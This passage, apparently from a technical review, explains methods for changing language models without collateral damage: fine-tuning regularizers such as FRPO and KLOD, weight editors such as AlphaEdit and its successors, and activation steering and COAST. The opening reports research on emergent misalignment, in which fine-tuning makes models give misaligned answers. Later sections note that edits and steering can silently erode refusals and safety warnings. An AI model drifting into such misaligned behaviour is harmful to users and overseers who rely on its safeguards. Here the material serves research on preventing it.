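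- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead had no effect.

All of these methods except the KL penalty depend on someone knowing about emergent misalignment. Before 2025, nobody would have chosen the safety examples or looked for the directions. The KL penalty doesn't require that knowledge because it penalizes any change in the outputs it covers.

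### Preparing a model for later tuning

The people who fine-tune a model are often not the ones who built it, and they may use no protection at all. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore try to make the original model harder to damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the model p. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward among all the models q that later training might produce:

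maximize over p the minimum of reward(q), over all q with average D(q‖p) ≤ ρ.

The radius ρ limits how far later training may go. Checking every such model would be impossible, but the minimum has an exact formula that depends only on the rewards of p's own answers. For a small radius it is roughly

average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward).

With a radius of 0.1, a model with an average reward of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.30 scores about 0.77. One with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores about 0.78, so FRPO ranks the second model higher. A larger standard deviation lowers the score because further training can easily make an answer more common if the model already gives it occasionally. For example, a model that complies with one harmful request in ten is closer to complying with all of them than a model that almost never complies.

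Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this on mathematics as well as safety. They trained copies of a Qwen model to solve about 73% of a set of mathematics problems and then fine-tuned them on 25,000 programming examples. Fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score to 42.3% for the copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only to 64.5% for the copy trained with the best FRPO setting. The FRPO copy learned to program just as well (62.4% against 62.5%). FRPO also preserved refusals better after fine-tuning on mathematics, again with similar scores on the new task, so the difference isn't explained by the FRPO models learning less.

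The protection has limits. The model still lost more than eight points in mathematics. The radius applies to the average over prompts, which Sabbaghi and colleagues chose on purpose so that later training could change a lot on its own task. An important behavior that concerns few prompts can therefore still change a great deal within the radius. Nor is the trained network sure to reach the optimum that the formula describes. (Work on certified regions of weights tries to replace such averages with proofs.)

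### KLOD

Fine-tuning can also make small factual edits, but it doesn't protect the model's other predictions even on the edited question. Training on "Bob works at Google" favors a higher probability for "Google". Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *KLOD* that the model can reach it by scoring "Google" higher or by scoring other words lower, in any pattern. Training keeps pushing the probability up even when it is already high, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 still lowers the loss.

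KLOD changes the objective in three ways:

- It stops pushing once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, usually 0.85.
- It penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other possible answers.
- It penalizes any change in the model's predictions within the question, before the answer begins.

Suppose that the original model gives UPS, FedEx and Google probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. UPS is then four times as likely as FedEx. An ideal KLOD edit raises Google to 0.85 and divides the remaining 0.15 in the same ratio, so UPS gets 0.12 and FedEx gets 0.03. An ordinary KL penalty on all three answers would counteract the edit, because it would also penalize the increase in Google's probability.

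Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, a similar method that uses the ordinary objective. Locality here means agreement with the model's answers before the edits, so an unedited model scores 100%.

| | LocFT-BF | KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| New answer learned | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| New answer given to rephrased questions | 55.8% | 47.4% |
| Locality | 1.9% | 44.8% |
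| General benchmarks (62.1% before editing) | 41.9% | 60.8% |

Most of the gain in locality comes from protecting the other answers. Without that term, locality fell to 9.2%. When the researchers replaced it with a KL penalty on all answers and dropped the protection within the question, locality was 32.9%. Such a large benefit for unrelated questions is surprising, since KLOD uses no retain set and never trains on them. Presumably the ordinary objective makes large and needless changes to weights that many questions share.

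The edits still changed more than half of the answers they should have left alone, and fewer rephrased questions got the new answer. On a Qwen model, KLOD also did better than LocFT-BF on rephrased questions (68.1% against 55.2%), but its locality was only 29.5%. The choice of what to preserve is also open to question. In the example, KLOD keeps UPS, the answer the edit was meant to remove, as the second most likely employer, and a system that samples from the probabilities would still give that answer about one time in eight.

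## Weight editing that avoids what other knowledge uses

Fine-tuning reaches a new answer through many small steps, and the engineer doesn't choose which weights those steps change. Weight editing calculates the whole change from an equation, so an engineer can write an invariant into the equation. For example, the equation can require the new weights to produce "Google" for Bob and the old outputs for a long list of other inputs. AlphaEdit includes a proof that the outputs on the list can't change. The proof is correct, but it covers much less than "all other behavior", and real models don't meet its main condition.

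### A layer as a store of keys and values

The feed-forward network in each layer works in two steps. It multiplies the incoming activations by one matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, which gives every neuron an activation. It then multiplies this list of neuron activations by a second matrix, W, and adds the result to the residual stream. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, follow earlier research in treating the second step as a lookup. The list of neuron activations is a key k, the output is a value v, and

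v = W · k.

When the model processes "Bob works at", one of the keys it computes represents Bob, and the value that key retrieves helps make "UPS" the likely next word. To correct the employer the model predicts, an engineer changes W so that the same key retrieves a different value.

The same matrix multiplies every key, so a change made for one key also affects any key that resembles it.

ROME and MEMIT both make such a change in four steps:

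1. Find the layers that matter for the fact. The engineer adds noise to the activations until the model loses the answer, then restores them piece by piece to see which ones bring it back.
2. Record the key, usually at the last token of the subject's name.
3. Search for a value that would make the model answer "Google", by adjusting the layer's output directly and leaving the weights alone for now.
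4. Calculate a change to W that makes the key fetch this value.

ROME changes only one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several.

### Calculating the update

The last step is a least-squares problem. Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁, and put the wanted values in V₁. Do the same for the facts to keep, with keys K₀ and values V₀, so that WK₀ = V₀ before the edit. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so engineers estimate K₀ from a sample, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The update Δ should minimize

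‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of all squared entries. The first term measures how far the new facts are from their wanted values. The second penalizes any change on the old keys, and since WK₀ = V₀, it equals λ‖ΔK₀‖².

Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the gap between the wanted values and the current ones. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

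(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0,

and solving for Δ gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly the old keys use each direction. The formula contains its inverse, so the update is small in directions the old keys use heavily and larger in directions they hardly use.

Because the second term is only a penalty, the update trades old facts off against new ones. Fang and colleagues blame this trade-off for the harm that long series of edits do, and AlphaEdit is their attempt to remove it. They look for the null space of the old keys, the directions that no old key uses at all, and let the update act only there. To find it, they calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys use it. From the directions with an eigenvalue of zero they build a matrix P, which removes everything outside the null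 space. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

The old outputs stay exactly the same, however large Δ is. This makes the penalty on the old keys unnecessary, so Fang and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the size of the update and another on disturbing the facts that earlier edits stored.

### A layer with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, outputs a single number, and has weights W = (2, 3, 0). The two old keys are (1, 0, 0), with output 2, and (0, 1, 0), with output 3. The new fact has the key (1, 0, 1), whose output is currently 2 and should be 5, so the gap is 3.

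The smallest update that closes the gap points along the key. It is 3 · (1, 0, 1) / 2 = (1.5, 0, 1.5), where 2 is the key's squared length.

| Update | New fact (should be 5) | First old key (should be 2) | Second old key (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1.5, 0, 1.5) | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest update changes the first old output because the new key overlaps with the first old key. Neither old key has a component in the third direction, so that direction is the null space. The update (0, 0, 3) lies within it and leaves both old outputs unchanged.

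MEMIT's formula also gives (0, 0, 3), for any λ above zero, because this update fits the new fact perfectly without changing the old ones. A penalty and a projection therefore give the same update as long as the edit can use a direction that the old facts don't use at all.

Adding a third old key, (0, 0, 0.1), with output 0 makes the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ 1, 1 and 0.01. None is zero, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and the edit is impossible. To avoid this, AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below a small threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.02, the third direction still counts as part of the null space, the update is again (0, 0, 3), and the output for the third old key moves from 0 to 0.3.

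| Method | New fact (should be 5) | First old key (should be 2) | Third old key (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Projection with a threshold of 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 4.97 | 2.03 | 0.29 |
| Penalty with λ = 100 | 3.51 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

Every method now gives up something. (The rows for projection leave out AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update.)

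### Knowledge leakage

Real models resemble the version with three old keys. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so none of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, and AlphaEdit can edit the model only because its threshold treats weakly used directions as unused.

They measure the consequence as knowledge leakage,

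‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

where Δ is now the sum of all edits so far. In the three-neuron layer it is 0.3. If AlphaEdit's proof applied in practice, leakage would stay at zero however many edits somebody made. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero and kept growing, and it was often larger than MEMIT's.

AlphaEdit is designed to prevent leakage, yet it leaks more than MEMIT, which only penalizes it. This is probably because MEMIT's penalty counts every old key, including those that barely use a direction. AlphaEdit has no such penalty, so in directions below its threshold, only the general limit on the size of the update reduces leakage.

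### What the projection contributes

In *FisherEdit* (October 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues questioned whether the projection does much of the preserving. In a layer of Llama 3 8B, they found that only a few dozen of many thousands of directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's default threshold. The matrix P is therefore almost the identity matrix and leaves most updates nearly unchanged. When they removed the projection but kept the penalty on update size, the scores for new facts, rephrased questions and locality were largely the same.

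The size penalty mattered far more. With a weight of 0.00001, successive updates grew by many orders of magnitude and the scores collapsed, while with a weight of 0.001 or more the updates stayed bounded. Varying the weight between 0.001 and 1 changed the average of the three scores by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. The penalty seems to work mainly by stopping the updates from growing out of control.

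In the three-neuron layer, limiting the size of an update can protect old outputs without using any information about them. A size penalty with a weight of 1 shrinks the update (0, 0, 3) to (0, 0, 1.5), which halves the leakage to 0.15 but also leaves the output for the new fact at 3.5 instead of 5. Nearly all real edits still succeed at this setting, so they lose much less.

When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, the edits disturbed other knowledge less (locality rose), but they succeeded much less often and carried over to fewer rephrased questions. The new fact needs some of the directions that old knowledge uses, as in the row for exact projection above.

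Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that a plain penalty can do as well as the projection. They gave MEMIT a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, like the one in AlphaEdit, and made 5,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Afterward, Llama 3 8B ranked the new answer first for 87.1% of the edited facts with MEMIT and for none with AlphaEdit. On GPT-J, an older model, AlphaEdit did better (95.9% against 74.5%).

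Fang and colleagues, however, report that adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editors raised editing scores by 28% and general ability by 43% on average. Both sets of results could be right if the projection helps editors that lack a size penalty like AlphaEdit's and adds little to editors that have one.

Yang and colleagues' editor, FisherEdit, drops the projection and penalizes changes to each weight according to its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. Estimating this information from 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions takes about 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours to prepare AlphaEdit's projection. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, locality was 75.7% with FisherEdit and 73.3% with AlphaEdit, but when the edits were made in three other orders, the averages were 73.9% and 73.8%. FisherEdit still led on rephrased questions (92.7% against 90.2%), so its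 clearest advantage on this test is in applying new facts across different phrasings rather than in protecting old ones.

### From 2,000 edits to 10,000

What follows matters mainly to someone who edits a model repeatedly, such as a company that corrects facts every week for years, because the small amounts of damage from each edit add up. Somebody who only wants to correct Bob's employer can ignore most of this material.

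In their main test, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. Even in these original results, AlphaEdit lost more than 20 points of locality despite its proof, and the locality score misses many kinds of change. AlphaEdit's scores on six general language tests held up through 3,000 edits.

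In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan repeated this test in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got nearly the same figures, 99.3% for the new facts and 69.0% for locality. They also read what the edited models wrote, and much of it was incoherent despite the good scores, which came from comparisons between two answers. The unedited models had the same problem because of a fault in the published code, but fixing it didn't make the edited models coherent. The researchers couldn't tell whether another fault or the editing itself was responsible.

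AlphaEdit worked well on some newer models and badly on others. The new answer ranked above the old one for 99.8% of the facts with Qwen2.5-3B, but for only 45.3% with Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the residual stream, so the value added may differ from the one an editor calculates. Results on Phi-3 were also poor, but they are weak evidence about AlphaEdit because the measurements on that model looked almost random even before editing.

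Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. On Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the score on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. All the edits concerned ordinary facts, so an engineer checking only facts would have missed the change in the model's refusals.

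One of their results is hard to believe. GPT-J preferred the new answer for 48.3% of the facts after 5,000 edits, no better than chance, but for 97.8% after 10,000. If the 10,000 facts include the first 5,000, more than 90% of the lost edits must have come back, even though nothing in the method restores them. The recovery seems more likely to be an artifact of the evaluation than a real effect, but Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

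The decline on Llama 3 8B is better established because two other groups also measured it. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (*EvoEdit*, 2025) and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, 2026) also made 10,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit. Locality scores in the three studies were 52.9%, 51.8% and 52.3%. A model that chose between the two answers at random would score 50%.

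### A spectral account of the collapse

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse by looking at the structure of the matrix W. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part measures how much of the key lies along an input direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength σᵢ, and returns the result along an output direction uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ are the dominant ones.

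Zhang and colleagues did three experiments on Llama 3 8B:

- They rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest parts, those that together hold 5% of the total strength. The model kept about 63% of its original performance on a set of language tests.
- They added random changes of equal size to different groups of parts. Changes to the dominant parts did serious harm, and changes to the weakest parts did almost none.
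- They made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. Performance was stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Over the same rounds the dominant directions rotated, until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions.

The experiment with random changes is the best evidence that damage to the dominant parts causes the loss, because every change was the same size. In the editing experiment, size and direction changed together. Zhang and colleagues also tracked one layer of GPT-J over 10,000 edits with MEMIT, and the overall size of its weights rose from about 106 to 20,947. Once the edits are 200 times as large as the original matrix, they largely determine the edited matrix's dominant directions, so the rotation may partly result from this growth.

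Growth in the weights also fits what the other two groups found. Yang and colleagues saw collapse when the penalty on size was too weak. Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing interference with earlier edits reduces the total change to the weights, provided that the edits don't conflict. This could explain why protecting earlier edits also preserves unrelated general abilities.

### Proposed repairs

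REVIVE, Zhang and colleagues' repair, can be added to any of these editors. It expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's input and output directions, then deletes every component that involves a dominant direction. In GPT-J, it kept the size of the edited layer at 163 after 10,000 edits.

EvoEdit, the method of Lyu and colleagues, also uses a projection but updates it with each new batch of facts. AlphaEdit calculates P once from the original knowledge, whereas EvoEdit also removes the directions that each new batch uses, so later edits avoid them. After 2,000 edits made one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

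The table shows scores in percent for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Editor | Tested by | New answer preferred on rephrased questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Lyu and colleagues | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| EvoEdit | Lyu and colleagues | 91.2 | 63.9 |
| AlphaEdit | Zhang and colleagues | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | Zhang and colleagues | 90.1 | 60.2 |
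| MEMIT with REVIVE | Zhang and colleagues | 84.6 | 62.2 |

Both repairs help a lot with the new facts but less with the old ones, since locality was already close to 90% before editing. General abilities benefited more than the old facts did, and models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their scores on the language tests.

BetaEdit, from Liu and colleagues, restores the penalty on old keys to AlphaEdit's objective and extends the projection to cover earlier edits, recalculating it every 1,000 edits. They tested it under harder conditions, making one edit at a time and counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most likely output. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit scored 73.2%, while AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored zero. BetaEdit also scored zero on this model without the restored penalty. The penalty mattered less on GPT-J, where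 it raised the score from 82.2% to 86.0%. Locality on Llama 3 8B, measured by the same rule, fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after.

BetaEdit also depends on where the editor takes its keys from. The benchmarks mostly give each edit its own subject, so keys taken from the last token of the subject's name differ between edits. When Liu and colleagues instead took the keys from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the edits interfered with one another. Even with earlier edits protected, only 54.7% succeeded on Llama 3 8B after 300 edits, and after 2,000 the model was ruined. They expect similar interference when several edits concern the same subject, as when Bob changes jobs, moves house and gets married.

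No repair can protect old keys exactly through an unlimited number of edits, because a layer has a limited number of directions. In the three-neuron layer, the edited key (1, 0, 1) and the first two old keys use all three directions, leaving no room for another edit. A feed-forward network in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so a perfect projection could protect at most 6,400 independent keys, old and new together. Lyu and colleagues prove that EvoEdit's projection is exact only if it takes every weakly used direction into account. For the practical version, which ignores these directions, they give a limit on the error.

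### The theorem and the wanted claim

Fang and colleagues prove that if an update to one matrix gives zero for every key in a set, that matrix's outputs for those keys stay exactly the same. The guarantee extends to every combination of those keys. In the three-neuron layer with two old keys, it covers (4, 7, 0), which nobody sampled. If every token of a text has a protected key in every edited layer, the edited model computes exactly the same output for the whole text as before.

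An engineer wants to be able to claim that an edit leaves the model's other behavior unchanged, but can't claim this even for other facts about Bob. A model processes text from left to right, so in "Bob works at" and "Bob is married to", it computes the key at "Bob" before it reaches the words that differ. The key is identical in both, so an edit that changes the value retrieved for the first sentence also changes it for the second. A projection can't protect the fact about Bob's wife, because protecting its key would also block the edit. Whether the model still gives her name depends on how later layers use the new value. This may be part of why AlphaEdit kept only 60% of the unrelated facts about edited subjects in the RippleEdits test described earlier.

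The edit can also change activations elsewhere in texts that mention Bob, because attention carries the new value from "Bob" to the words after it. This can happen even if each matrix still gives the same output for every sampled key. The sample consists of facts from Wikipedia, so there is no particular reason to expect it to cover the keys a model uses when it writes code or refuses a dangerous request. Like any retain set, the sample could also include facts that should change with the edit, such as who works at UPS.

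The guarantee also depends on what people do with the update afterward. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers institutions, such as hospitals, that each calculate their own edits and merge them into one shared model. An existing merging method multiplies each update by a matrix of weights before adding the updates together. In the three-neuron layer, a matrix that mixes the first and third directions could turn (0, 0, 3) into (0.6, 0, 2.4), which changes the first old output again. When ten participants divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, up to 14% of the merged update lay outside the null space, although each separate update was almost entirely inside it. The new answer won for 79.7% of the facts, compared with 97.1% when one editor made all the edits, and locality fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. Plain averaging keeps the merged update inside the null space because it only multiplies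 each update by a number. Sugawara and Okada also derive matrix weights for AlphaEdit that bring both scores close to a single editor's.

This kind of editing is of little use for the concise assistant. No single subject has a key that stands for "write shorter answers", and holding a list of old outputs fixed would mostly preserve the wordiness the engineer wants to remove.

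## Activation steering and behaviors that move together

Activation steering suits the concise assistant better than weight editing does, because an engineer who has found a direction for brevity can apply it to almost any answer. Setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model exactly, as deleting a prompt does. While steering is on, it usually changes many other behaviors too.

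### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, describe what is now a standard recipe. They collected multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behavior and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the residual stream at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference,

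v = average of ( a(question, answer with the behavior) − a(question, opposite answer) ),

where a is the recorded activation. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out. While the model writes its answer, they replace each activation h in that layer with

h′ = h + m · v,

where the multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m weakens the behavior.

The vector also captures any other consistent difference between the two sides. Suppose an engineer contrasts short answers with long ones, and only the long ones contain safety warnings. With one axis for length and another for warnings, a short answer might be at (0, 0) and a long one at (2, 1). The brevity vector is then (−2, −1), which points away from warnings as well as length. If the short and long answers both contain warnings, the vector is (−2, 0).

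Panickssery and colleagues found that steering hardly affected two Llama 2 models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although large multipliers made the models' writing worse. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, it can't show whether a model's written answers have lost their warnings or examples.

### Overlap and later layers

Adding a steering vector v to an activation changes its component along another behavior's unit direction f by f · v, which is zero only if v and f are perpendicular. If the directions for brevity and for giving examples have a cosine of −0.3, a push of length 2 toward brevity moves the activation 0.6 away from giving examples. A residual stream with 1,536 dimensions has room for at most 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably represents many more concepts than that.

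Later layers then transform the push. Suppose that thoroughness and admitting uncertainty have perpendicular directions in the layer where the engineer adds the vector, and that the next few layers change small pushes as follows:

| Push | The same push a few layers later |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), toward thoroughness | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1), toward admitting uncertainty | (−0.4, 1) |

The steering vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty are orthogonal, yet steering with the first makes the model admit more uncertainty, and steering with the second makes it less thorough.

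Two behaviors can also move together because the same words express both. A very short answer has little room for an example, whichever directions in the model represent brevity and the use of examples.

### The cross-effect matrix

To find out how common such side effects are, Ong, Sim and colleagues built a cross-effect matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). It has a row for each behavior they steered and a column for each behavior they scored. They listed 67 behaviors, such as empathy and making the smallest possible code change, and computed a vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They did this for three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own behavior, depending on the model. For each of these, the researchers took four steps:

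1. They found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text.
2. At five strengths within that range, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts, including coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline harmful requests.
3. They had another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behavior, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and then averaged the slopes over the prompts.

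The average slope times the width of the range gives the total change in one behavior when somebody steers another.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviors, and steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. These counts depend on which behaviors are on the list, just as including fridgeons inflates a count of changed facts.

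One pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise together while punchy and minimal answers become rarer, or the reverse. Length alone doesn't account for this pattern, because differences in length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance, so steering makes these behaviors change together much more than they normally do. Still, about half of the significant side effects were mostly independent of the pattern, and an engineer who checked only how elaborate the answers were would miss many of them.

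The broad pattern is more reliable than any single entry. A second judge model's scores closely matched the first's on a subset of the answers. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's and judge's rankings agreed well enough to meet the study's standard for only four of the behaviors.

### Opposite effects and forecasts

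A common way to predict side effects is to calculate the cosine between two steering vectors. Cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for steering A and watching B as for steering B and watching A. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs, so no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both correctly. Thoroughness and admitting uncertainty form such a pair on Gemma-3-4B, with the same signs as in the example above. The best of several symmetric measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction also didn't indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

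Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects from the model's ordinary, unsteered answers. From these they learned a matrix W, which predicts the activations a few layers later, and a probe r for each behavior, which estimates from those later activations how strongly the behavior is present. The forecast for steering behavior i and watching behavior j is

rⱼ · (W vᵢ).

In the two-behavior example, this gives 0.5 in one direction and −0.4 in the other. Learning W and the probes took between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix.

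For the tenth of side effects it ranked as largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine did almost as well on the effects it ranked as largest (66% to 75%), and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it was generally better than the plain cosine at ranking all of a vector's side effects, and that it covers behaviors for which nobody has a working steering vector. A simple list of which behaviors usually move most was better at finding the largest effects, but making that list requires the measured matrix.

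### Steering toward shorter answers

Of the 67 behaviors, a tendency to give minimal answers is the closest match to the concise assistant. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward it across the full range of strengths lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90, two of the largest effects in that model's matrix.

Whether these changes are collateral depends on who made the request. Many people who ask for shorter answers would be glad to lose the unrequested suggestions, but a tutoring company may need the examples. The engineer can't settle this from the matrix, but can use it to list the behaviors to decide about before writing invariants.

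The researchers' definition of a minimal answer creates a more serious problem. It includes leaving out "unrequested background, caveats, or follow-up information", and the bleach warning in the earlier mold example is an unrequested caveat. Losing the warning is therefore part of the target change and would count as a success in a test of that change. An engineer who wants to keep warnings should build the vector from pairs in which both answers contain one. The engineer would still have to test the steered model, because even a vector that encodes only brevity can cause later layers to suppress warnings.

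Results from one model may not carry over to another. Strictness in refusing borderline requests was more closely tied to the elaborate-versus-terse pattern on Qwen2.5-7B than on the two Gemma models. A team that steers one model for brevity and finds its refusals unchanged should therefore test refusals again after switching models.

### Perpendicular vectors still interfere

If overlap between vectors were the only cause of side effects, making the vectors perpendicular would eliminate those effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* by making the vectors for five personality traits exactly perpendicular to one another in two models with 8 billion weights. They then steered each trait up and down and had GPT-4o mini score all five traits in the answers from 1 to 5.

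On Llama 3 8B, the original openness vector changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. With perpendicular vectors, these changes were 2.9 and 3.0 points. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on the other model, Ministral. Making the vectors perpendicular also made the writing less fluent, probably because it removed something the traits share that the model needs to write well.

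Moving the vector to another layer doesn't reliably help. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so the choice of layer determines the kind of interference. In a milder case, *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model toward nervousness using a vector that had a 0.6 correlation with the carelessness vector, and carelessness changed less than nervousness did. That experiment covers only one pair of traits, and a side effect smaller than the intended effect can still matter.

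Correcting a side effect tends to weaken the intended change. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models to adopt various styles and compared the answers with neutral ones of similar length. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly, for instance, made its answers less professional. A judge model rated the friendly answer more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons. The researchers then tried to restore the lost style with prompts, steering and two kinds of fine-tuning, which often helped but commonly weakened the style they had originally prompted for. Cho and colleagues suggest that the same choice of words makes an answer both friendlier and less professional. If so, no adjustment to the steering vectors will fully separate the two.

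### COAST

Engineers can also look for the push that disturbs everything else least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, express this as an optimization problem and solve it with a method called COAST. It starts with an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length one. The new activation x must also have length one, and its alignment with the target must equal a chosen value α:

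d · x = α.

Many different activations meet these conditions. To choose among them, take any other direction f that represents a feature of the text. Moving from h to x changes the alignment with f by f · (x − h). Squaring this change counts increases and decreases alike. Since (f · δ)² = δᵀ f fᵀ δ for any shift δ, averaging over all the other features gives

average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = average of f fᵀ.

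COAST looks for the permitted x with the lowest value.

The matrix Σ sets how heavily to penalize a shift in each direction. Suppose there are two axes and Σ = diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A shift of length 0.1 along the first axis has a penalty of 9 · 0.1² = 0.09, and the same shift along the second has a penalty of 0.01. Suppose also that the target direction d lies halfway between the axes, at (0.71, 0.71), and the activation has to move 0.1 toward it. If we ignore the condition on length, the shift with the smallest penalty is proportional to Σ⁻¹d.

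| Shift | Movement toward the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.071, 0.071), straight toward the target | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| (0.014, 0.127), the cheapest | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The shift with the lowest penalty is longer, but most of it runs along the axis where changes are penalized less. The condition on length usually rules out such a simple formula, so COAST approaches the best point in small steps.

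Nobody can list all the features a model represents, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ as the average of h hᵀ over the model's activations h on a sample of text. Changes along directions that the sample uses heavily are then penalized more. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ does the same for old keys in weight editing, and in both cases the sample is a kind of retain set.

How much a model uses a direction is a poor guide to how much that direction matters. Safety warnings, for instance, are rare in ordinary text. If they depended on the second axis in the example above, COAST would disturb them more than a plain push would (0.127 against 0.071). The framework lets an engineer give chosen features extra weight, but someone still has to choose those features, as with any list of invariants.

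Nguyen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion weights on six short benchmarks unrelated to the steering, covering subjects such as science, common sense and arithmetic. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. The comparison with a simpler method, Slerp, is less flattering. Slerp keeps the activation's length and turns it straight toward the target, which is also what COAST does when every direction is equally costly. Average accuracy over a range of steering strengths, in percent, was:

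| Model | Slerp | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41 | 71.39 |

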